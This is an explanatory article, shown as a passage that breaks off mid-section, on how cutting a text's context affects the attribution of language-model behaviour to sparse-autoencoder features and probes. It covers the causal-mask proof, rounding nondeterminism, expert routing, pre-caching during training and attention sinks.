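# How Cutting the Context Affects the Attribution of Language Model Behaviour to Internal Features

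## Language models, internal features and the ways a text can be cut

A language model is a program that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to hold conversations. Training sets billions of numbers inside the model, and any rules it follows in choosing words are contained in those numbers rather than written by a person. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out those rules. A common method is to look for features, which are measurable patterns in what a model computes while it processes a text, and use them to explain the model's behaviour.

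An explanation of a model's behaviour in terms of internal features is based on some stretch of text, and researchers seldom use all of it. They may stop the text at the word where a feature is strongest, drop the beginning to save computation, or show a person a dozen words around the interesting one and ask what the feature means. Whether the explanation still holds depends on which of these they did and on what they were claiming.

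### From text to activations

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual way to build a vocabulary of tokens is byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) demonstrates it on the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair is "ab", so it is replaced by a new symbol, d, and the string becomes "dcddc". Now "dc" is the most frequent pair, and replacing it with e gives "ede". On a large body of text, the same procedure gives most common words a token of their own and leaves rarer ones in pieces. Vocabularies typically contain between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026).

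Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, with one vector for each position in the text. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020). Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into a probability for each token that could come next.

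The word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river and in a sentence about a deposit. By the end of the stack, as Barolo points out, the two have become very different, because the surrounding words have left their mark. Attention is the part of a layer that makes this possible. The other part, the feed-forward block, works on one position at a time, so attention alone carries information from one position to another. It does so through several units called heads. In slightly simplified notation, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write what a head adds at position i as

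headᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, summed over all positions j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j after the previous layer, and W is a matrix, fixed by training, that determines what the head copies. The attention weight aᵢⱼ is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, and for each i these shares add up to one. The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets a position draw information only from itself and earlier positions. Because the feed-forward block also processes each position separately, later text cannot change what the model computed at earlier positions. A position's prefix is all the tokens before it.

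Some models have no causal mask. Baptista and colleagues describe next-token transformers, the design set out above, as the dominant language models. They also discuss BERT, an older model that fills in missing words from the context on both sides, and newer diffusion models that work on a whole sequence at once. Conclusions that depend on the causal mask may not hold for these models.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and probes

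The numbers a model computes at one layer and one position are its activation there. A feature is a direction or unit in those numbers that researchers treat as representing something, such as a topic, a language or an intention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes features as hypotheses about the variables the model uses, and distinguishes them from components such as neurons and attention heads, which are part of the model's architecture.

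Single neurons would be the obvious candidates for features, and they mostly disappoint. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mention one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to get around this mixing. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes the strength of feature i as

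fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

In this formula:

- x is the model's activation at one layer and one position;
- wᵢ is a list of weights of the same length as x, learned in training, and the product wᵢ · x is large when x points in the direction that wᵢ picks out;
- bᵢ is a single learned number that shifts the threshold;
- ReLU replaces any negative result with zero;
- fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, which is zero when the feature is off.

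The second half, the decoder, multiplies each fᵢ(x) by that feature's direction dᵢ, then adds the results and a constant to approximate x. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises the use of many features at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the copies captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the SAEs may have missed as much as a third of what the model was computing at that layer.

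The encoder takes as input only x, the vector at one token's position. A feature's activation can depend on the rest of the text only through information that attention has already moved into x. A cut can therefore change a feature's activation at a token only by changing x at that token.

Researchers often want one number to summarise a feature's activation across a whole text. A common choice is its highest activation at any position t, maxₜ fᵢ(xₜ). The peak token is the token where this maximum occurs.

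A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train directly on a model's activations. They collect texts with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, record the model's activations on them, and fit weights that tell the two groups apart. An SAE needs no labels, but people have to work out afterwards what its features stand for. With a probe, researchers choose the label at the start, but they still don't know whether the model uses the pattern the probe has found.

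### Three claims about one feature

Suppose a model gives a false answer and a researcher reports that a deception feature "was behind it". She could mean that the feature was active on the text, that certain words in the text activated it, or that the feature caused the false answer. Researchers can easily shift from one of these claims to another in a report, though each needs its own evidence.

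A researcher can show that a feature is active with one run of the model, by feeding in the text, applying the encoder and reading off the feature's value. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a Python function in which the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt".

Showing which tokens caused the activation requires changing the text and running the model again. The same team tried the misspelling "rihgt" in two other programming languages, where the feature fired, and in walking directions in English, where it did not. The feature also fired on a division by zero. So the letters alone were not the trigger, and the team settled on errors in code as the better description.

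Such tests can also count against a feature's description. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text, which earlier work had read as a sign that they encode reasoning. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into the ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. The 45% figure includes quite small shifts. In that configuration, 23 features in 100 showed a large effect and 55 showed a negligible one. The team tested 248 of the features that survived this test further, using tailor-made counterexamples, and none met its criteria for a reasoning feature. The features' greater activity on reasoning text was real, but it did not show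 that they encode reasoning.

To show that a feature caused the output, researchers intervene on the feature while keeping the text the same. They can remove the feature and see what changes (ablation), or raise or lower its activation while the model generates (steering). Templeton and colleagues noted that their experiments with typos showed only that the code-error feature responds to bugs. When they then forced the feature to three times its usual maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message. This shows what the feature can do at an unnaturally high activation, but ablation can test whether it affected the output on a particular ordinary text.

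Strong activation turns out to be a poor guide to the answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated every active feature to see how far each one favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, had one of the five largest effects and ranked 70th by activation. Attribution did much better, with eight out of ten. It estimates the effect of an ablation without performing it, by multiplying the feature's activation by the output's sensitivity to a small push in the feature's direction:

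attributionᵢ = fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · g)

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the chosen output changes as each number in x changes. The team itself called the example somewhat cherry-picked.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) reported similar results more recently in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They had the model Gemma-2-9B complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical score had ranked first for the task barely changed this probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the correct answer. They chose this example after seeing the results, but their wider tests cover four pairings of a model with a sparse autoencoder. Among ablations that had any effect, a gradient-based prediction got the direction of the change right in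 91% to 97% of cases, while predictions from a linear probe were right in 17% to 35%, which is worse than chance.

The mismatch arises partly from how an SAE is built. Liu and Deng (2026) stress in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the encoder weights wᵢ determine when a feature activates, while the decoder direction dᵢ determines what it contributes once active. These need not match. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature that responds reliably to the word "primary" but is nearly useless for steering, and another that makes a model write about hair although the tokens that activate it are not hair words. They found few features that scored high on both response and steering.

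A feature's effect also varies from text to text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and seldom found that the output shifted in a consistent direction. Researchers who measure a feature's contribution on a shortened text therefore need to check whether it holds for the full text.

### Cutting the model's input and cutting the observer's view

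This example uses the sentence "The river rose until the bank gave way near town" and assumes that each word is one token and that an SAE has a feature for the edges of rivers and lakes. The activations in the table are invented to illustrate the cuts.

| Token | Full text | Right truncation after "bank" | Left truncation before the second "the" | Display window of four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
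| The | 0 | 0 | – | hidden |
| river | 2.1 | 2.1 | – | hidden |
| rose | 0.8 | 0.8 | – | hidden |
| until | 0 | 0 | – | hidden |
| the | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| bank | 7.4 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| gave | 1.9 | – | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| way | 2.2 | – | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| near | 0.5 | – | 0.1 | hidden |
| town | 0 | – | 0 | hidden |

In the full text the peak token is "bank", at 7.4.

Right truncation removes the text after a chosen token and runs the model on what remains, in this case "The river rose until the bank". Every surviving token keeps its activation because of the causal mask, but the maximum over the text can change if the cut removes the peak token. If the cut had come one word earlier, removing "bank", the maximum would have dropped from 7.4 to 2.1 and the peak token would have become "river".

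Left truncation removes text from the start, so the model reads "the bank gave way near town". The word "bank" has lost most of its prefix, including the word that showed which kind of bank it is, and its activation falls to 1.2 in this example. The size of the drop in a real model would have to be measured, and for some features losing the earlier words might make no difference.

A display window is the stretch of text that an observer sees, regardless of how much the model read. Here the model has read the whole sentence, but the observer sees only "the bank gave way", marked with the original activations. The activation of 7.4 is still shown, but without the mention of a river, the observer might reasonably guess that the feature has to do with lenders giving in to their customers.

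The window required no new run, but both truncations did because they change the model's input, so the figures in their columns are new measurements. The left-truncated text and the window both begin at "the" and can look much alike on the page, but "bank" is at 1.2 in one and 7.4 in the other. A reader of a paper cannot tell from an excerpt alone which of the two it is.

Published work contains both display windows and truncated inputs. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with display windows, which are short passages from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly, coloured token by token. Liu and Deng reproduce a similar panel, from which a second model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote a description of a feature. The window is that second model's entire input, so it can misread "bank" just as a person would. Ma and colleagues cut the texts to 64 tokens before running the model, so no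 token had more than 63 others before it. If a chunk comes from the middle of a document, the model is missing text on both sides. Researchers who stop a model's written reasoning partway and make it answer at once are also truncating on the right, but new text follows the cut.

The cuts affect the three claims differently. The feature is still active on "bank" after the right truncation and under the window. The left truncation also tests what caused the activation. The fall from 7.4 to 1.2 is evidence that something in "The river rose until" was responsible, though it does not identify "river" as the cause. None of the four columns shows whether the feature caused the output. Testing that would require removing the feature at "bank" and checking whether "gave" becomes less likely as the next word. The text truncated after "bank" is long enough for this test, because the model computes its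 prediction of the next word at "bank", but it is too short to reveal any effect on "town".

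## Why text after a token cannot change that token's activation

In the river example, cutting the words after "bank" left the feature's activation on that token at 7.4 because of the causal mask. A short proof shows that later text cannot change any feature's activation on a token, given premises that hold for most language models. These premises fail for some models and for some ways of measuring features.

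### The proof

The argument needs five premises:

- The vector that enters the model at a position depends only on the token there and on its place, counted from the start of the text.
- Attention at a position reads only that position and earlier ones.
- Everything else in a layer works on each position separately.
- The SAE encoder or probe reads the vector at a single position.
- The weights are fixed, and the same inputs always produce the same numbers.

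Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, express the flow of information through such a model in a pair of formulas. With slightly different symbols, they are

xₜ⁰ = E(sₜ, t)

xₜᵏ = Fₖ(x₁ᵏ⁻¹, …, xₜᵏ⁻¹)

Here sₜ is the token at position t, and E turns it into a starting vector. The residual stream at position t after layer k is xₜᵏ, and Fₖ is everything layer k does. The list in the second pair of brackets stops at t.

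Suppose two texts have the same first t tokens, but one stops there and the other continues. We want to show that, after every layer, the model has the same vectors at positions 1 to t in both runs.

Before the first layer, the vectors at positions 1 to t are identical in the two runs, because each depends only on a token and its position. Suppose they are identical after layer k − 1. For any position i ≤ t, layer k computes xᵢᵏ from only the vectors at positions 1 to i. Those vectors and the function Fₖ are the same in both runs, so xᵢᵏ is too. By induction, the vectors at positions 1 to t are identical after every layer. The encoder therefore receives the same xₜ in both runs and gives every feature the same activation.

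The induction has to cover all positions up to t to rule out indirect influence, such as "town" affecting "river" in one layer and "river" affecting "bank" in the next. The mask blocks the first step of every such path. Later words also don't reduce the attention given to earlier ones, because the attention shares at "bank" add up to one over the six words ending with "bank".

The proof also holds if the second text continues with different words after the token, so replacing the later text leaves the token's activation unchanged, just as deleting it does.

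The cut has to fall between tokens. With the byte-pair rules from the earlier example, "abcababc" becomes the tokens "abc", "ab" and "abc". If a researcher cuts the string after four characters and converts the remaining text to tokens again, the result is "abc" and "a". The second token is now "a" instead of "ab", so the proof does not cover its activation.

*N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of this result. The tool describes a neuron by the contexts that activate it, starting from texts on which the neuron is highly active. In each text, it finds the token where the neuron is most active and deletes all later sentences, since in models that read from left to right these "cannot affect neuron activation". Removing text before that token can change the activation, so the tool measures the neuron again and restores earlier tokens until enough of the activation has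 returned.

### Rounding

Companies that run language models depend on the same result. Prefix caching stores what a model computed for the opening of one request and reuses it for later requests that begin the same way, even if they continue differently. Chunked prefill processes a long prompt in pieces, computing the early tokens' activations before the later tokens are processed. If later text could affect earlier positions, both methods would corrupt the model's answers.

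Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, tested both shortcuts on 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The model was Qwen3 4B Instruct, set to choose its most probable token every time. Rane used kernels (low-level arithmetic routines) that add numbers in the same order regardless of what else the machine is processing. On all 3,380 questions, the model wrote exactly the same text with either shortcut as without it. In the chunked runs, 1,982 prompts were long enough for the software to split.

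The experiment compared generated texts rather than activations, but even small differences in activations can change the text. With ordinary kernels, prefix caching changed 29.6% of the texts. This does not count against the proof, because restarting the software with the same settings changed 24.6%, and submitting the same questions in a different order changed 29.0%.

Rounding causes these differences. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each sum rounds back down, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The premise that the same inputs always produce the same numbers depends on exact arithmetic, so it is only approximately true on a graphics chip.

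The effect also occurs when a machine handles one request at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports tests under this condition, using tasks of about ten requests each. With prefix caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. With it on, Qwen2.5-7B departed from the uncached run in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when its weights were compressed to four bits. Caching changes how many tokens the model processes in a single pass, which can change the order of the additions. Deleting the end of a text also changes how many tokens a pass contains.

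A researcher who runs a text with and without its ending may therefore see an activation differ in its last digits. She can rule out other causes by repeating the comparison with kernels like Rane's. These differences would matter mainly when two tokens almost tie for the peak, or when a feature is close to its threshold for activating.

### Models and features that break the premises

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens, but they have no causal mask, so each patch's activations can depend on every other patch. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained SAEs on the layers of one such model, CLIP ViT-L/14. One feature, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background. They used attribution to trace the activation to spilled pills elsewhere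 in the picture, and found that the feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Cropping the image around the floor patch would have removed what caused the feature to fire there.

To test such attributions, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and restored patches one by one. The feature's activation recovered faster when they restored the patches with the highest attribution first than when they started with those where the feature was most active. They also inspected 100 features at each layer by hand. The patch where a feature peaked was rarely different from the cause of its activation in the first eight layers, but the two differed in about 14% of cases at layer 22, though the team admits these judgements are subjective. In a causal language model, the cause of an activation can also be far from the token where it peaks, but it is always at or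 before that token.

Diffusion language models also lack the causal mask. They start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the strongest features at each position from one step to the next while one such model, Dream-7B, answered 800 mathematics questions. In the deeper layers, these features kept changing after the model had chosen the token at that position, especially when it filled in the positions it was surest of first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to attention in both directions. Some of the blanks filled in afterwards were earlier in the text than that token, so these changes do not measure the effect of later text alone.

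Even with a causal mask on attention, later text can change a token's activation if another part of the layer mixes positions. Many large models replace the single feed-forward block with several, called experts, and a router that assigns tokens to them. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of routing. In token-choice routing, each token's own vector determines which experts process it, so the proof still holds. In expert-choice routing, the layer ranks all the tokens for each expert and gives the expert only the top few. A later word with a high score can then push "bank" out of an expert's selection, changing its vector.

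The routing can leak a lot of information. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) considers a model with nine such layers, in which an average of two out of 16 experts process each token. The routing choices could carry more than 50 bits per token, whereas identifying one token in a vocabulary of 200,000 takes fewer than 18. In training runs with a two-billion-parameter model, the prediction error fell abnormally when the ranking covered chunks of 512 tokens. Shuffling the tokens removed the drop, which suggests that the model had learned to use the leaked information.

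When a model is writing, the later tokens do not exist yet, so the system needs a substitute for the ranking. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024), which uses a ranking to decide whether a block processes a token at all, describes two. One trains the router so that its output for a token is enough to make the decision, and the other adds a small network that predicts whether the token would have ranked high enough. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) instead compares each token's score with a cutoff. All of these make the choice independent of later text. A researcher studying such a model needs to know which rule it was using when she recorded the activations.

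A BatchTopK SAE, the type used in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), uses a similar ranking to keep only the largest activations across a whole batch. If that ranking is switched on during measurement, a strong activation on a later token or in an unrelated text can push a weak one on "bank" to zero. Using a fixed threshold instead of the ranking prevents this.

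### Scores for a whole text

The proof concerns the activation at one token, but cutting the text can still change a score for the whole text. In the river example, the maximum would change if the cut removed "bank".

Suppose a feature has the activations 0, 0.2, 1.4, 0.3 and 2.1 on a text of five tokens. Cutting the text after the third token leaves the first three activations unchanged, as the proof requires. But the maximum falls from 2.1 to 1.4, the peak moves from the fifth token to the third, and the mean falls from 0.8 to about 0.53. If an SAE takes in an average over a whole turn of conversation, its features also depend on later tokens.

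A feature's maximum activation can only rise or stay level as a text grows, while its mean can rise or fall. Cutting the text immediately after the peak token therefore leaves the maximum unchanged. But a researcher has to run the model on the later text to know which token is the peak. While the model is still writing, a later token may exceed the highest activation so far.

### How later text shapes features during training

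The proof holds the weights fixed. Training changes them, and there later text does have an influence.

In training, the model predicts the next token at every position, and the loss measures the error in these predictions. The gradient of the loss shows how to adjust each weight to reduce it. The vector at "bank" contributes to the prediction of "gave". Later positions also attend to "bank", so the error in predicting "town" depends partly on what the model computed at "bank". Adjusting the weights to reduce that error can change what the model computes at "bank" when it next processes a similar text.

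In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call the result pre-caching, where the model computes something at one position that doesn't help predict the next token but will be useful later. They contrast it with a simpler possibility, breadcrumbs, where the features most useful for predicting the next token also happen to be useful later. To distinguish the two, they invented myopic training, which blocks the gradient from the loss at one position to the vectors at earlier positions. A myopic model can still read its earlier vectors, but training never rewards it for making them useful for later predictions.

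They first tested this on an artificial task. Each input includes a random number x. The correct output is sometimes x and sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous inputs. A small two-layer model can do this if it computes sin(10x) at every position in advance, whether or not a later output requires it. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the normally trained model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one had an error of 1.03. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

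On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier positions reached only 5.33. So the model kept most of the benefit of earlier text without pre-caching. But Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Its importance also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports computation tied mainly to the next few tokens in one setting, and preparation further ahead in another that required it.

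Rofin and colleagues took this analysis down to single features. For a chosen position i and layer k, they split the gradient of the total loss into three parts:

direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*), summed over all j other than i

shared = Σ ∇Lⱼ*, summed over all j

∇Lⱼ is the gradient of the loss at position j, where the model predicts token j + 1. ∇Lⱼ* is the same gradient computed with xᵢᵏ held constant, which leaves out every path through that vector. The difference ∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ* is therefore the contribution of the paths through xᵢᵏ. Adding the three parts cancels the starred terms and leaves the full gradient.

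The causal mask prevents xᵢᵏ from affecting positions before i, so their terms in the pre-cached part are zero and only predictions at later positions contribute. In the forward pass, the mask lets information flow only from earlier positions to later ones, so the training signal flows from later positions back to earlier ones.

The shared part exists because a model uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at one position, training may produce weights that compute it, and those weights will also compute it at positions where it has no use.

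Two toy tasks test these ideas. In Majority, a sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens drawn from whichever appeared most often. In Conditioned Majority, the second half consists of the tokens that most often came directly after "A". To solve this task, a model can mark each token that follows an "A" and count the marked tokens later. During the random half, neither the running majority nor the mark helps predict the next token.

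Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer models with and without myopia. They also trained untied versions, with separate weights for the two halves, so that the halves could not share what they learned. The table gives accuracy on the first token of the second half, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | Normal | Normal, untied | Myopic | Myopic, untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
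| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Only the myopic models failed, and only on the task where one layer has to compute something that the next layer uses at a later position. Similarly, in both tasks, probes recovered the features from the random half least well in models that were both myopic and untied.

For a more demanding test, the team trained a six-layer model to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello, using random games written as lists of moves. Earlier research had found that such models represent the board internally, though not very reliably. In any position, flipping the disc on some occupied squares would leave the set of legal next moves unchanged. A model that only had to predict the next move could ignore those squares.

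The team then fitted probes for the squares and repeated the whole training run with the same data in the same order. At each step, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the model towards its final representation of a square. The table shows the 95% intervals for the totals. Positive numbers mean a part helped build the representation.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
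|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that do not affect the next move, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero. The model still learns these squares, though less well, from the other two parts. The pre-cached part comes entirely from later predictions, and its interval lies above zero. The shared part appears to be larger, but it includes signals from earlier positions as well as later ones, so later text explains only some of the learning. These figures come from a single training run and cover the 16 central squares.

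A tiny four-layer model trained on children's stories had a loss of 2.53 after normal training and 3.29 after myopic training. This gap is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found in the larger GPT-2, so size alone cannot determine how much a model gains from pre-caching. The two experiments also used different texts and amounts of training. Myopic training hardly weakened grammatical features such as parts of speech. In the normally trained model, pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far into the story a token was, and in the middle layers it contributed more than the direct part did.

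Repeating the training of a large model would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B the team used an approximation. They removed an SAE feature at its peak token and divided the total change in later predictions by the change in the immediate prediction. To do this, they had to keep ten tokens after the peak, which Foote and colleagues could discard because they measured only the activation. The ratio ranged from 0.002, for a feature described as references to scripts and stylesheets in web code, to about 13,700, for one linked to class and method definitions. Features for code and formal structure were common at both extremes.

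The approximation assumes that the model fits its data perfectly, and it describes the finished model rather than its training history. A high ratio is not a sign of planning either. Features with high ratios were less useful than others for predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which Rofin and colleagues take as evidence for breadcrumbs.

Later text can thus help explain why a model has a feature, but not why the feature fired at a particular token. In Conditioned Majority, a model that has learned the mark applies it to a token because the previous token is "A", whatever comes later in the sequence. The model learned the mark because later predictions in its training sequences depended on it.

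## What removing earlier text does to activations

Cutting the start of a text can change the activations on every token that remains. The proof for right truncation does not apply here, because it compares texts that begin with the same tokens. Researchers have to measure the change, which varies with the model, layer and feature.

### Attention weights after a cut

An attention head first gives each token a score and then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

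aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢₖ), summed over all positions k ≤ i

The score sᵢⱼ measures how well the key at position j matches the query at position i. Removing an earlier token takes its term out of the softmax denominator, so the weights on all the other tokens grow.

Suppose an attention head at the third token of a text computes a feature from the first three tokens. The result is a weighted sum: each token's value for the feature is multiplied by that token's attention weight, and the three products are added.

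| Token | Value for the feature | Weight in the full text | Weight after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.6 | – |
| Second | 2 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Reading | | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The first token contributed nothing to the reading, but removing it raised the reading from 0.6 to 1.5 because the 60% of the head's attention it had received was redistributed among the remaining tokens. The first token has no meaning that opposes the feature, though someone who saw only the two readings might infer one. A cut can also lower the reading. If the value of 2 had belonged to the first token, removing that token would have lowered the reading from 1.2 to zero.

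In general, if the full text gives a reading h, and the removed token had weight a and value v, the new reading is

h′ = (h − av) / (1 − a)

If the remaining tokens' attention scores and values stay the same, removing a token leaves an attention head's output h unchanged only if the token had no attention weight (a = 0) or its value vector equalled the output (v = h).

The calculation assumes that the surviving tokens keep their scores and values, which may not be true in a real model. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position, so deleting ten tokens from the start gives every later token a different starting vector. Llama models encode the distance between two tokens, which the cut doesn't change. But in both kinds of model, the surviving tokens can no longer attend to the deleted ones, so from the second layer onwards the head receives different vectors.

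Some experiments keep the remaining tokens at their original positions. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this by giving the model the whole text but blocking attention to the earlier tokens. The attention weights still change as in the table, because the blocked tokens drop out of the sum.

### The first token as an attention sink

Many heads in trained models behave like the one in this example, which puts a weight of 0.6 on a token that contributes nothing. They send a large share of their attention to a few tokens, usually including the first, regardless of what those tokens mean. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. The same tokens often carry massive activations, which are values in a few residual stream channels that exceed the usual scale by orders of magnitude.

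Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the two arise together in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention does the same thing to it in every text, which is to multiply its vector by a fixed matrix. This turns the vector towards one particular direction, s. A feed-forward block in an early layer then adds to a few channels an amount close to

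λ (s · h)²

where h is the token's vector after rescaling and λ is a very large number for those channels. The residual stream carries the result through the middle layers until a block near the end cancels it. In between, each layer rescales the vectors to a standard length before reading them. On a token with massive activations, the huge values crowd out everything else, so the rescaled vectors of quite different tokens become almost identical. Many heads have learned to send attention to this nearly constant vector.

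The effect comes from the position rather than the word. When Sun and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text, 98.4% to 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations, depending on the model. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. The same tokens rarely had massive activations at later positions. Full stops and newlines sometimes do, because they attend mainly to themselves in early layers.

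Left truncation can therefore turn an ordinary token into a first token. Cutting the river sentence before the second "the" puts that word at the start, where it would probably develop massive activations, and "bank" would attend heavily to it. In the three-token example, the token with the value of 2 would come first, and massive activations could swamp that value. The reading might then fall towards zero instead of rising to 1.5.

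Many tools put a special marker at the start of every text, and the marker then serves as the sink both before and after a cut. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Delisle and Tan (2026), shows how much this can matter. Delisle and Tan measured the share of all variation in a middle layer's activations that lies along a single direction. A share close to 100% is a sign of massive activations. They then repeated the measurement without the first position or any special markers. These are the results for texts of up to 128 tokens:

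| Model | All tokens | Without first position and markers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, start marker added | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, start marker added | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama when the text has a start marker, nearly all the variation along this direction comes from the first position. Without the marker, the direction's share of the variation in Llama stays above 90% even when the first position is left out, which suggests that some later tokens also have massive activations. In Gemma-2-2B, the dominant direction almost disappears without the marker, so an ordinary first token does not seem to take over the marker's role. Sun and colleagues' result for Llama and Qwen may therefore not hold for every model family.

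The massive activations carry little information about the text, but the models depend on them. When Delisle and Tan replaced the component along the dominant direction with its average over all tokens, Llama's prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used the average for each position instead, the loss stayed at 2.60, so the model depends on having a large value in the right position, regardless of which text the value came from.

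Massive activations cause problems for SAEs. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features that a standard SAE was allowed to activate were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction. Many of these features depend on the random start of the SAE's training. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. A researcher who removes earlier text and then examines the new first token may well be looking at such features. Delisle and Tan could largely avoid them by excluding features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, or by removing that direction before training the SAE.

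Changes to a model's architecture can reduce massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained several seven-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra rescaling step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed their measure of attention sinks. One form of gated attention, in which the current vector controls how much of a head's output gets through, suppressed both massive activations and attention sinks. In models built this way, moving a token to the front may have a smaller effect, though the remaining attention weights must still add up to one.

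### Comparing full and truncated prompts

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team measured how left truncation affects the whole residual stream. They reported the test in the fifth post of a series on how models recall facts, which began with *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan et al., 2023). Earlier in the series, the team found that early layers mostly assemble names and other expressions from neighbouring tokens. They suspected that the first 10% to 20% of layers generally process nearby text, and that information from further back enters in later layers.

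The team took prompts from the Pile, a large collection of texts, and recorded the residual stream at a token after each layer. Then they cut the prompt down to the last few tokens, ran the model again and compared the two vectors for the same token using

similarity = (x − μ) · (x′ − μ) / (|x − μ| |x′ − μ|)

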